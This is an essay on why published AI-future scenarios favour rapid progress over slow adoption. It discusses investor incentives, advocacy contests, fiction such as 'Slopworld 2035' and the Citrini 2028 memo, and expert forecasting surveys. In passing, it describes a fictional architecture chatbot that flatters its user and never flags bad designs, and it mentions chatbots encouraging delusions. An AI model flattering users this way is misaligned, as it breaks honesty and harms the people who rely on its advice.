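Investors pay now for profits that a company may earn later, so a company that needs money benefits from a story of large and early growth. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) introduced a start-up that aims to automate all work. They called the potential market "absurdly large" because the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year. They also listed investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross among their backers.

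However, two of the three founders expect AGI in 2045 or later and consider an intelligence explosion implausible. They said so in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in which Patel disclosed that he had invested in the company. They also expect automation to make the economy double in size every year or two, and their pitch depends on an enormous market rather than an early superintelligence.

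AI companies earn money when customers use AI, so investors would dislike a future in which capabilities improve quickly but adoption takes decades. They would have no obvious reason to prefer an intelligence explosion to a future in which existing AI spreads quickly through offices. Stories about large markets therefore help companies raise money, whether or not they involve rapid AI progress.

Companies also have to explain their products to customers. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sometimes described GPT-5 as easier to use rather than much more capable, although the surrounding hype undercut the message. OpenAI also sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use AI, and a company that sells this kind of help can benefit from saying that adoption is difficult.

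The evidence that fundraising shapes what large AI companies say about the future is mostly indirect. For over 20 years, sociologists have studied how expectations about new technology affect its development, and an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S) describes how excitement attracts money and people. This shows that optimism can be profitable, but an executive who profits from a forecast may also believe it.

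### Why research gets more attention than ordinary work

Leading AI executives often emphasise what AI will do for research. Erdil and Barnett (2025), in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, point to essays and interviews by Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Three of the five benefits Amodei lists in one essay are advances in research. Erdil and Barnett call this view "surprisingly influential" given the lack of rigorous economic arguments for it. They estimate that research and development accounts for only about 20% of US labour productivity growth since 1988, so they expect automating ordinary jobs to be worth much more than automating research.

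Erdil and Barnett attribute the emphasis partly to a mistake about what researchers do. If research were mostly abstract reasoning, which AI models are good at, AI could automate science before most other work. But they examined 14 tasks of medical scientists and judged that only six needed abstract reasoning alone. Others involved handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or using laboratory equipment. An AI that could do all this could probably do many ordinary jobs too.

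Automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. Erdil and Barnett thought in 2025 that a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably stop one early. They called their alternative the "general automation explosion" and admitted that the name was less catchy than "intelligence explosion".

One commenter on *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* rejected its explanation of why people emphasise research. The commenter argued that they do so because automating research is so valuable: a company can pay to automate one narrow task, or it can create 100,000 artificial researchers who automate 100,000 tasks. But the commenter also thought that people gave too little attention to a future in which automated industry makes everyone rich for a decade before it destroys them. Writers who argue against an intelligence explosion can also face suspicion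 about their motives. Another commenter wondered whether the article was an attempt to promote a start-up. After Mechanize launched, Fortune reported that some people also questioned the integrity of Epoch AI, where all three Mechanize founders had worked.

### Warnings about unlikely dates

People who fear AI have a good reason to discuss early dates that they consider unlikely. If a warning would prevent harm H, the precautions cost C and the danger has probability p, the warning is worthwhile when

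p × H > C

If the harm is 50 times as large as the cost, any chance above 2% justifies the cost. This is why people insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, reasons in a similar way. It tells entrants to its contest *Superintelligence Imagined* that superintelligence "may be coming soon" because AI researchers see a 10% chance of it by 2027. The researchers' estimate was for "high-level machine intelligence", as the institute acknowledges in a note. A 10% chance can justify a warning, but it leaves a 90% chance that the event won't happen by that date. If ten organisations issue warnings on this basis, the public hears ten warnings about 2027 from people who expect a later date.

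Someone who expects slow adoption to cause serious harm in the 2050s can wait longer before warning people. But predicting early dates is also risky for advocates of caution, because they lose credibility when their warnings prove false. They also have a reason to discuss nearer and more familiar harms, since Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs and mental health raised concern more than warnings of extinction did.

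### Attention, grants and prizes

Ethan Zuckerman writes in Prospect (*Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird*, 2025) that bold claims are the best way to attract attention in technology, and that *AI 2027* brought Kokotajlo "into the limelight". This is a columnist's observation, but it is consistent with the Upworthy trials, in which negative headlines got more clicks.

Journalists may also neglect adoption out of habit. Sara Watson argues in the Tow Center's *Traps of Ideology and Unexamined Positions* that critics of technology often attribute its social effects to the design of a device, which leaves less room to study how people adopt and use it. She partly blames major media outlets for promoting criticism with such faults in Nieman Reports' *Tech Criticism and Its Discontents*. A journalist who thinks this way will look to AI laboratories to learn how work will change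 and spend little time in workplaces such as insurance offices.

Some video makers depend on donors who care about the message as well as the audience. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a formula for donors to AI safety videos:

adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

They then divide the result by the cost. "Audience" gives extra weight to influential viewers, and "fidelity" reflects the importance of the message and how well the video conveys it. "Alignment" runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches the donor's values. Suppose a ten-minute video gets a million views, people watch 33% of it on average, and audience and fidelity are both 1. Before dividing by cost, it scores 3.3 million if the donor fully agrees with the message, and −1.65 million if alignment is −0.5. A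 donor who fears that superintelligence is near could give a negative score to an excellent video arguing that it is decades away, while a donor with the opposite view could give the same video a positive one.

The results are rough. One video maker replied that corrected data would raise his score from 18 to 389 adjusted minutes per dollar, and *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* objects that viewing time is the wrong measure if donors want people to act. Mox still advertised a paid fellowship for 20 video makers as "attention arbitrage", saying that a dollar buys about two hours of viewing. These donors fund videos about safety, which could include slow dangers. It is unclear how much money goes to videos about ordinary adoption.

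Contest rules can dictate when AGI arrives in a story. For the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, which opened in 2022 with up to $100,000 in prizes, 144 teams designed a hopeful world for the year 2045. The rules required that AGI had existed for at least five years by then and that technology was advancing rapidly. Every team that followed them therefore described a future with AGI by 2040, whatever its members expected. In CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest*, the description of the second-prize world begins in 2045, five years after AGI arrives. A reader who doesn't know the rules could easily mistake that premise for a forecast.

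The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, states that entries had to be plausible but did not have to describe the most probable future. The rules allowed stories driven by AI's spread through the economy, because AI had to transform the world "sector by sector", but they excluded worlds in which AGI arrived after 2040 or never. Entrants wrote a timeline of events from 2022 to 2045 and two accounts of a day in someone's life.

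The Future of Life Institute's later contests were closer to campaigning. In 2024 the institute offered a top prize of $20,000 and five prizes of $10,000 for educational material about superintelligence and its dangers, and received more than 180 entries. *Keep The Future Human* offers over $100,000 for digital media that spread the ideas in an essay by the institute's director. These contests are good evidence of what the institute wants people to discuss, but we can learn little from them about what the entrants would have written without a prize.

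### Critics who repeat the industry's claims

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, accuses many critics of helping the industry they criticise. He calls their work "criti-hype" because they accept a company's exaggerated claims about its technology and present them as dangers. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects this idea to Cory Doctorow's complaint about Meta. Investors like to hear that Meta's technology is extraordinarily good at making people buy things, and a critic who warns that Meta can control minds makes the product sound just as powerful. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* makes the same charge about claims that AI will destroy humanity.

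According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel also argues that academics who condemn technology's harms often study fashionable inventions that few people use yet. Edgerton makes a similar complaint about historians. If Vinsel is right, writers of diffusion-led stories would have less research to draw on.

The charge of criti-hype is strongest when a critic's only evidence is the company's own publicity. It fits *AI 2027* less well, because the team made its own forecasts and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over its approach to risk. Even so, an independent forecast that makes a company's product sound powerful can help the company raise money, whether or not the forecaster wants that.

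### What slow stories offer their authors and readers

Narayanan and Kapoor have benefited from their argument too. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that the success of their essay persuaded them to spend more time on the subject. They renamed their newsletter after the essay, which they are expanding into a book they plan to publish in 2027. They admit that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but they kept "normal" to offer a clear alternative to the idea of superintelligence. Like the AI Futures Project's title, theirs is memorable but causes misunderstandings, and it led some readers to think that they expected nothing much to happen.

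Narayanan and Kapoor report that the AI strategists they talked to had begun to doubt their own approach "because of all the hype", and that the essay supported the strategists' intuitions and what they had seen at work. People who introduce AI into organisations know the obstacles well, so their agreement is useful evidence about adoption so far. But a manager whose company has been slow to adopt AI may also enjoy reading that slowness is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor are describing responses to their own essay, and we can't tell from their account how much each reason contributed to the agreement.

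In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic who attributes the essay's popularity to wishful thinking admits to sharing the wish. That explanation is a guess, not based on a survey of readers. If it is right, some stories of slow progress appeal to readers because they are comforting, which could partly offset the attention that alarming stories receive.

Professional habits may also favour slow forecasts. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* observes that most economists who study AI do not consider that it might improve itself. Leaving this out will usually make a model predict slower growth, even if the economist who built it never judged self-improvement unlikely. The magazine also finds a gap in most work on explosive growth, which ignores the practical constraints of running an AI laboratory.

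### Motive and error

An incentive to make a claim is a reason to check it, but does not make it false. Some suspected motives also turn out not to exist. AI Impacts concluded that predictions of human-level AI probably do not follow the Maes–Garreau law, which says that people predict a technology they want will arrive just within their own lifetimes. The law would otherwise have explained early dates for AI.

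Once a predicted date has passed, readers can check the claim without knowing the author's motives. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than it had then. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. People could see the mistake from the number of radiologists, whatever he stood to gain. Kokotajlo's motives in 2021 also didn't affect the accuracy of his technical predictions, which even his opponents praise.

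An author's motives matter more when the predicted date is still in the future and readers have to trust the author's judgement. An executive's confidence that AI will transform the economy within five years is weak evidence if the executive would have sounded confident anyway. Any data or reasoning behind the claim can still be good, and readers can assess it separately. The critic who thinks people like *AI as Normal Technology* because it is comforting, for example, still considers Narayanan and Kapoor "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

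## Can a diffusion-led future be told as a story?

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the best-known case for slow diffusion, but they decline to turn it into a scenario. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say the AI Futures Project often asks them what the world will look like in 2027. They answer that it will look much as it did in 2025. The forecasters then ask about 2035, 2045 or any other year by which AI will have transformed the world, and consider the lack of concrete scenarios a deficiency in the framework.

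### Why Narayanan and Kapoor write no scenarios

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that forecasting by scenario makes sense only within the AI Futures Project's worldview. They think a technology's social effects come from complicated interactions with its users, so nobody can predict them from what the technology can do. Most observers did not expect AI companions to become so common, or foresee "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that flattering chatbots seem to encourage. Many people did predict that AI would soon manipulate elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor say has not happened. They think nobody can predict AI's social effects three to five years ahead, even for the AI that already exists.

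They also stress that people, firms and governments can still bring about very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*, so they regard their essay as a recommendation as much as a prediction. Being partly a recommendation is, alone, a weak reason to avoid stories, since the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2040*, also a recommendation, as a detailed story.

The argument from unpredictability is stronger, especially for institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect individual users to change their habits slowly but fairly predictably. Institutional reform is less certain because many parties have to agree. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. A writer in 1980 could have set its modernisation in 1990, 2000 or 2020, and each date would have been wrong. The same writer could still have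 told a good story about it, with a near miss, a public inquiry and a contractor in trouble, so unpredictable diffusion may still be easy to narrate.

### The case for being concrete

*AI 2027* defends its method on two grounds. Writing out the whole picture makes authors notice questions and connections they had missed, and public predictions let everyone see years later who was right. One of the scenario's predictions about adoption has already proved wrong. It has the US Department of Defense waiting until late 2026 to sign large contracts with AI companies, but the department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in mid-2025. Because the scenario gave a date, readers can tell that it predicted slower adoption on this point than actually occurred.

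In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Scott Alexander acknowledges the early contracts. He also complains that the group could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to give a probability of transformative AI by any particular date. The two compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have imagined an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Alexander points out that industrialisation and electrification were 50 to 100 years apart. He guesses that Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar gap in mind, but can't tell whether they would also accept 25 years or 200.

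He wants a date because it affects what people should do now. He argues that even a crisis 25 or more years away deserves some preparation, and he lists slow problems that earlier generations left too late, such as climate change, antibiotic resistance and housing shortages in big cities.

A forecaster can satisfy this demand by publishing a table of years and probabilities instead of a story. Narayanan and Kapoor already make some testable predictions, for example that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events. They are also building a system to warn when AI agents become capable enough to transform particular fields, because they think people should put more effort into measuring the present. They could give rough dates for adoption without inventing the events in between.

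Alexander's other main argument could make diffusion easier to write about. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. Before a hospital can use a tool for predicting sepsis, it has to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the tool to its systems and train its doctors, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can just open ChatGPT. Alexander, himself a doctor, cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

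Those studies date from around 2024 and count users. They don't show that hospitals or law firms had reorganised their work, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. But a doctor who quietly checks her treatment plans with a chatbot is a better subject for a story than a purchasing committee, because she makes her own decisions and may have something to hide.

*AI 2027* avoids most of the difficulty because it needs very few adopters. Alexander explains that its argument depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. A writer can show each of these making a decision, which is impossible with thousands of hospitals.

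### What happened to the 2021 forecast

"What 2026 Looks Like" is a rare chance to check a story of this kind against events. Narayanan and Kapoor say Kokotajlo was right about the technology but wrong about the direction of its social effects. Getting the direction wrong is worse than getting the timing wrong, because a forecast that is three years early still describes the right events.

The technical predictions probably did better because AI capabilities follow trends that a forecaster can extend. As developers train bigger models with more computing power, test scores rise. No similar trend shows how voters, parents or insurance companies will react. This suggests a third explanation for the shortage of diffusion-led stories, besides such futures being unlikely or hard to narrate. Writers who take the uncertainty seriously may not believe any version enough to publish it.

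Pace-driven stories have the same weakness in their social parts. *AI 2027* also has to predict what Congress, Chinese spies and the American public will do. But it has a technical forecast to build its timeline around, and if AI improves on schedule while Congress does nothing, Kokotajlo and his colleagues can say they were right about the main point. A diffusion-led story is mostly about how people and institutions react, so if it gets those reactions wrong, it has little else to be right about.

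The difficulty matters less to authors who aren't trying to forecast. They can use a story to illustrate a danger or explore a possibility without expecting it to come true, and several have written diffusion-led stories this way.

### An architect replaced by a chatbot

In titotal's "Slopworld 2035", a company called Vastum buys an architecture firm, dismisses 99% of the architects and offers customers a chatbot instead. A property developer named Thom uses it to design a block of flats, and it never tells him an idea is bad. The finished building overheats in summer, develops black mould and has decorative steps that keep wheelchair users out. The design also leaves out a boiler room, so Thom has to convert a flat into one. He still makes a larger profit than usual, because the design was so cheap, and a housing shortage leaves the residents with little choice.

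AI secretly does very little of Vastum's work. Conventional software fits ready-made rooms together, and low-paid workers in India take over when the chatbot frustrates a customer. The one remaining architect has an absurdly short deadline to replace the materials with the cheapest ones that look similar. Investors cover the losses because they expect the AI to improve. Other industries copy the method, and experts who object seem to be protecting their own jobs. The US lays off 90% of its air traffic controllers, and planes crash. Finally, a warning system built with AI mistakes a large group of balloons for nuclear missiles and starts a war that ends civilisation.

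Much of the tension comes from the reader knowing things that Thom doesn't. The story works as satire and its AI improves only modestly, so until the ending titotal borrows almost nothing from the intelligence explosion. A gradual decline has no obvious last scene, and nuclear war provides one, only a few months after the government connects the warning system to its missiles.

To get that far, titotal also has to remove nearly everything that could slow adoption. In the story, the government waives most building regulations and repeals the law protecting disabled people's access. Technology companies control most of the media, and successive presidents hand them more power. In a commentary, titotal admits that the story needs this extreme concentration of power, because the public already distrusts technology companies and would otherwise probably force through regulations.

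The commentary calls the whole scenario very unlikely, but more plausible than the usual stories of AI catastrophe because it does not require superhuman AI. It also warns readers not to confuse fiction with forecasting, since a story has to present one course of events as what happened and encourages readers to suspend disbelief. "Slopworld 2035" remained a forum post and got far less press coverage than *AI 2027*.

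### Two ordinary days

Owen Cotton-Barratt's "Some Days Soon", which appeared in his newsletter around April 2026, describes a Sunday and a Monday in the life of an unnamed official, addressed as "you". The story contains no catastrophe. On Sunday, an AI coach gives the official painting tips, and an AI mediator tries to plan a family holiday. The mediator has spoken to every relative in private, so they can all be honest about an aunt's unpopular cruise. It also uses the wrong ages for the official's nephews or nieces, two and five instead of four and seven. Another AI prepares to ask the landlord to share the cost of a deck.

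On Monday the official goes to work at a foreign ministry, which is preparing for international negotiations on AI. As the official writes an angry email to a colleague, an assistant on the screen shows a face with a raised eyebrow. The official vents to the assistant, then invites the colleague to a mediated conversation. Most countries agree that AI should not broadly replace human judgement without international coordination, but none wants to slow down alone. One group of countries quietly delays the talks so it can finish training a better AI negotiator.

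That delay is the only serious race in the story, and Cotton-Barratt borrows it from pace-driven scenarios. Without the talks, the largest open question would be whether the landlord agrees to the deck. But the official's small decisions show what living with AI might involve. One new assistant is cheaper than the old one and almost as accurate, but it scores 94% instead of 98% on "epistemic cooperativeness", a measure of whether it really tries to help its user believe true things. The official decides to use it only for unimportant tasks.

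Most of the diffusion in Cotton-Barratt's story takes place before it begins. For instance, during a walk with the dog on Sunday evening, a podcast explains that politicians became more honest after voters gained tools for checking their claims. That change would have involved elections, lost careers and resistance from people who benefited from lying, so it could have been the plot of a much longer story.

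The story seems to have reached few people. A listing in Reletter's *Strange Cities* shows what appear to be 16 likes and two comments about two months after publication. One commenter thought that the human character only slowed the AIs down at work. The newsletter may have a small audience, so these figures are weak evidence about the appeal of quiet stories in general.

A story can also cover a long period by looking back on it. Cotton-Barratt's "A brief history of the automated corporation", published in *Strange Cities* in 2024, is narrated from 2041. A fictional historian can pass over ten uneventful years in one sentence, which a month-by-month narrative cannot do.

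### A memo from June 2028

The diffusion-led story with the largest known effect came from finance. On 22 February 2026, the firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a text of about 7,000 words written as a memo to investors from June 2028. In the opening, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, they call it "a scenario, not a prediction" and ask whether success in AI could be bad for the economy.

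Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) summarises the feedback loop behind the crisis. AI improves, and companies use it to cut their payrolls. People who lose their jobs or fear losing them spend less. Companies then protect their profits by buying more AI, and the loop starts again. The memo uses "Ghost GDP" to describe the part of the resulting growth that appears in national accounts but never reaches consumers, since machines don't spend money on things like holidays or mortgages.

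| Date in the memo | What happens |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | The first layoffs raise profits and share prices |
| October 2026 | The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, peaks near 8,000 |
| Early 2027 | Using AI becomes routine, even for people who don't know what an AI agent is |
| April 2027 | The rating agency Moody's downgrades the debt of software companies |
| September 2027 | Zendesk, which sells customer service software, breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan |
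| November 2027 | Financial markets crash, and regulators tighten the rules for life insurers |
| June 2028 | Unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak, and house prices in San Francisco have fallen 11% in a year |

Investment firms really did borrow $5 billion to buy Zendesk in 2022. The lenders assumed that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. In Citrini's story, AI agents settle customers' problems without Zendesk's software, and the loan falls to 58% of its original value. The lenders should be able to absorb the loss, because their investors cannot withdraw their money for seven to ten years. But much of that money belongs to life insurance companies, whose regulators make them raise capital or sell assets at a bad time.

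Mortgages come next in the memo. The borrowers have excellent credit records and made large down payments, but lenders assumed that they would earn roughly the same salary for up to 30 years. AI has made that assumption unsafe for office workers. By June 2028 most of the borrowers are still paying, after giving up holidays and using their savings.

The memo says that losses never cause a crisis by themselves and that the trouble starts when people have to recognise them. This also gives a storyteller events to narrate. Thousands of companies may adopt AI gradually, with nobody in charge, but a rating agency's downgrade or a borrower's breach of loan terms happens on a particular day. The memo marks these moments with invented news headlines that include dates and the names of real news agencies. It has no protagonist, but its readers know the institutions and may own shares in them.

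### How Wall Street reacted

On the Monday after publication, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by more than 800 points. DePorre (2026) named the memo as the main reason but noted that investors were already nervous about AI. Many companies that appear in the memo did worse than the market. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%, and IBM lost 13%.

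It is uncertain how much of this the memo caused, because share prices from a single day cannot separate its influence from that of President Trump's tariffs or other news about AI. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". TheStreet Pro considered fear of AI more important than the tariff dispute, but pointed out that the financial media spent most of the day blaming the dispute.

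The ideas in the memo were not new to its readers. TheStreet Pro's columnist had been discussing the same fears for some time, and thought the memo differed mainly in tying them to specific dates. Fortune (2026) reports that James van Geelen, the analyst behind Citrini, had warned on a podcast in April 2025 that a sword was hanging over white-collar workers. That warning is not known to have moved any share prices. Ten months later, the memo presented a similar warning as a story with dates, and the financial press treated it as a cause of the day's losses.

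The comparison is imperfect, because by February 2026 AI had improved and investors were more anxious. Citrini also ran one of the most popular finance newsletters on Substack. Even so, the episode is good evidence that people will read and share a diffusion-led story, at least when their money is at stake.

Some readers of the memo soon asked why the US central bank could not end the spiral by creating money. Others answered that it could, but that the memo was about the risk that help would come too late or be too small. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days (Lichtenberg, 2026). In April, Citrini said it had received "semi-credible" death threats over its hypothetical scenarios, though it did not single out this one.

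Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* offers investors a more cheerful story. It keeps Citrini's premise that AI will be as capable as its supporters hope, but reaches the opposite conclusion. If the same AI can lead to either a crash or a boom, something other than AI progress must decide between them, and the obvious candidate is how firms, workers and governments respond. The crisis in Citrini's memo still depends on AI continuing to improve, since improvement is one step in its feedback loop. But the memo is diffusion-led on balance, because delaying adoption by ten years would remove the crisis, while stopping AI progress in early 2027 might only soften it.

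Adding the memo to the six well-known single stories in the inventory also changes the count. If each author or team counts once, there are now two diffusion-led stories and two pace-driven ones.

### Slow causes and sudden events

The memo covers little more than two years, so it is a fast story even though adoption drives it. A diffusion story with a crash or mass layoffs can still be slow if the pressure builds for long enough beforehand. Debts, pensions and long contracts all depend on assumptions about the future, and a slow change can make one of those assumptions fail on a particular day.

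Suppose a household earns $150,000 a year and needs $120,000 for its mortgage and other unavoidable costs (the numbers are invented). As AI spreads through the family's profession, its income falls by 3% a year. After *n* years it earns

$150,000 × 0.97ⁿ

which is about $121,000 after seven years and $118,000 after eight. For seven years the household can pay its bills, and in the eighth it cannot. If thousands of neighbours have similar jobs and similar mortgages, many of them will fall behind at around the same time. A writer could set this crisis in 2040, after more than a decade of slow adoption, and still have a deadline, a turning point and a town full of characters.

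A crash therefore speeds up a story's events without changing their cause. The household's income would fall in the same way if AI had stopped improving years earlier and employers were still learning to use it. But readers who hear that AI destroys the economy by 2028 could easily remember the memo as another prediction of very rapid progress, like *AI 2027*.

The slow version would probably have alarmed investors less. A fund manager has to act on a crisis that may be two years away, but can leave one in 2040 to a successor. It is impossible to know whether investors would have read the slow version at all unless somebody writes it.

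### The missing friction

Fortune notes that the memo's plausibility depends on how much "friction" AI can remove from daily economic life. Friction includes the habits, contracts and inconvenience that keep customers from leaving. In the memo, AI removes almost all of it, just as regulators and hostile voters lose their power in "Slopworld 2035". Both stories are diffusion-led, but they keep the plot moving by removing the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to last for decades, so neither describes slow diffusion.

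"Some Days Soon" has a little more friction, from stubborn relatives and a landlord who wants something in return. But its title places the change in the near future, and its characters already rely on AI for nearly everything. None of the three shows capable AI spreading slowly through cautious institutions, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome.

Several of these authors say they are filling a gap. titotal wrote partly as "pushback" against other frightening stories, Citrini called its scenario "relatively underexplored", and the Foresight Institute chose its two futures for the same reason. The AI Futures Project also promised prizes for the best scenarios that differed from its own. Yitzi's slower version was still pace-driven, and no diffusion-led reply seems to have become well known. This is only weak evidence that diffusion-led stories are hard to write, because the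 offer mainly reached readers of *AI 2027*, who may have been more interested in superintelligence than in subjects like hospital administration.

### Other forms than the thriller

Older fiction shows that slow social change can support a good story. Thomas Mann's *Buddenbrooks* follows the decline of a merchant family over four generations. George Eliot's *Middlemarch* is about marriages, debts and reputations in a provincial town as political reform and the railway approach. Readers keep reading because they care about the characters, whose choices depend on changes that none of them controls. A novelist could treat the invented hospital group in the same way, with a radiologist who trains fewer students each year and a daughter who decides not to follow her into medicine.

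Such a book would be of limited use to someone who wants to know what AI will do. Eliot and Mann wrote about a past they could research or remember. A novelist writing about 2041 has to invent the world as well as the family, including the wars or recessions that a realistic story would need over so many years. Such a novel also takes years to write, and its picture of AI may be out of date by the time it is finished. A thriller set over two years is quicker to write, and its author can publish it while the subject is in the news.

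The attempts so far suggest that a slow future is harder to write as a thriller than as other kinds of story. A writer can make diffusion exciting by adding a financial crash, a hidden fraud or a race between governments, and the Citrini memo attracted readers that way. Satire, a day in someone's life and a retrospective from 2041 depend less on fast events, but no example in those forms is known to have drawn a comparable audience. The form may not explain the difference, because there have been few attempts and their authors started with very different numbers of followers.

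## Does the dominance of fast stories say anything about how likely they are?

Few people have tried to write stories about a future in which AI spreads slowly through society. This may be because few informed people expect that future, in which case the number of stories of each kind would be a fair guide to informed opinion. It would be a poor guide if expectations of rapid progress are simply more likely to become stories.

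### From stories back to expectations

Suppose that a share *p* of informed people expect a pace-driven future and the rest expect a diffusion-led one. If *R* is the selection ratio, then

pace-driven stories ÷ diffusion-led stories = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × *R*

The odds that a published story is pace-driven equal the odds that an informed person expects a pace-driven future, multiplied by the selection ratio. If 30% of informed people expect such a future, the odds among expectations are 3 to 7. With a selection ratio of 10, the odds among stories are 30 to 7, so 81% of the stories are pace-driven even though most informed people expect something else.

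A reader has to work backwards from the stories to the expectations. Suppose 80% of well-known stories are pace-driven, or odds of 4 to 1.

| Selection ratio | Share of informed people who expect a pace-driven future |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (slow stories have the advantage) | 89% |
| 1 (no selection) | 80% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 29% |

The 80% is only an example, and the small inventory of well-known scenarios was split more evenly. But a more careful count would not help much, because the same count could occur with a large majority of people on either side. Only separate information about the ratio, or about what people expect, can narrow the range. Even then, the result would describe opinion, and informed people can be wrong about the future.

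### What people say when asked

Survey respondents do not have to write a story, find a publisher or attract readers. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI experts worked for AI companies or studied AI policy. Superforecasters have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

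Respondents estimated how likely each of three scenarios was to best match AI's capabilities at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a human can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days.

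| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), reports that AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 62%, almost the same as the economists did. Every group considered the rapid scenario the least likely of the three.

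Putting these figures into the formula gives very different selection ratios depending on which scenarios count as pace-driven. If only the rapid scenario counts, the economists' 14% would need a selection ratio of about 25 to produce a literature in which 80% of stories are pace-driven. If the moderate scenario counts too, the ratio would be only 2.5. We can't tell from the survey which is right, because its three scenarios describe what AI can do and not how widely people use it. Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms or difficulties with integration could delay the use of AI.

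The economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress, but their median forecast for US economic growth was 2.5% a year for both 2030 and 2050, barely above the recent average of 2.4%. The reason they mentioned most often was that technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electrification, cars and personal computers did. This combination of highly capable AI and gradual economic change is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and it is the one missing from the UK government's 2026 scenarios. So a view that hardly appears in stories is common among these economists.

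The formula uses a share of people, but the survey's 14% is an average of probabilities. That average could mean that 14 in every 100 economists are certain of rapid progress and the rest rule it out, or that every economist gives it a 14% chance. The answers are closer to the second case, since about three quarters of the economists gave the rapid scenario 20% or less. Very few of them would write a rapid story if people wrote only about the future they considered most likely.

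### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of 339 experts considered a similar set of three scenarios in 2025. The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, lists Narayanan among its authors. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expects 23% of the panel to call progress "rapid" at the end of 2030 and 28% to call it "slow".

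These figures are often mistaken for probabilities, and the institute first reported them that way. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), pointed out that the question asked for shares of a future vote. The panel's 23% is therefore an expected vote share, which can differ greatly from a probability. For example, a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. The institute corrected its wording. The later survey by Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities, so its figures are a better guide to how likely fast progress is.

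In April and May 2026, the panel's median expert also gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, if this happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. On the same condition, experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

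Kokotajlo's and Lifland's January 2026 medians were about 20 and 15 years earlier than the experts'. Different definitions explain little of this gap. The panel's AGI has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas the AI Futures Project's has to match the top experts. But the panel also requires the system to be on sale and to cost no more than five times as much as human labour, which could make its date somewhat later.

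Both *AI 2027* and the heads of the leading AI companies therefore predict much faster progress than the typical panellist does. But the panel still expects AI to be important. In the same survey, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be comparable to electricity's, and another 35% that it would be greater. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity, but an effect of that size by 2040 would arrive much sooner than electricity's did.

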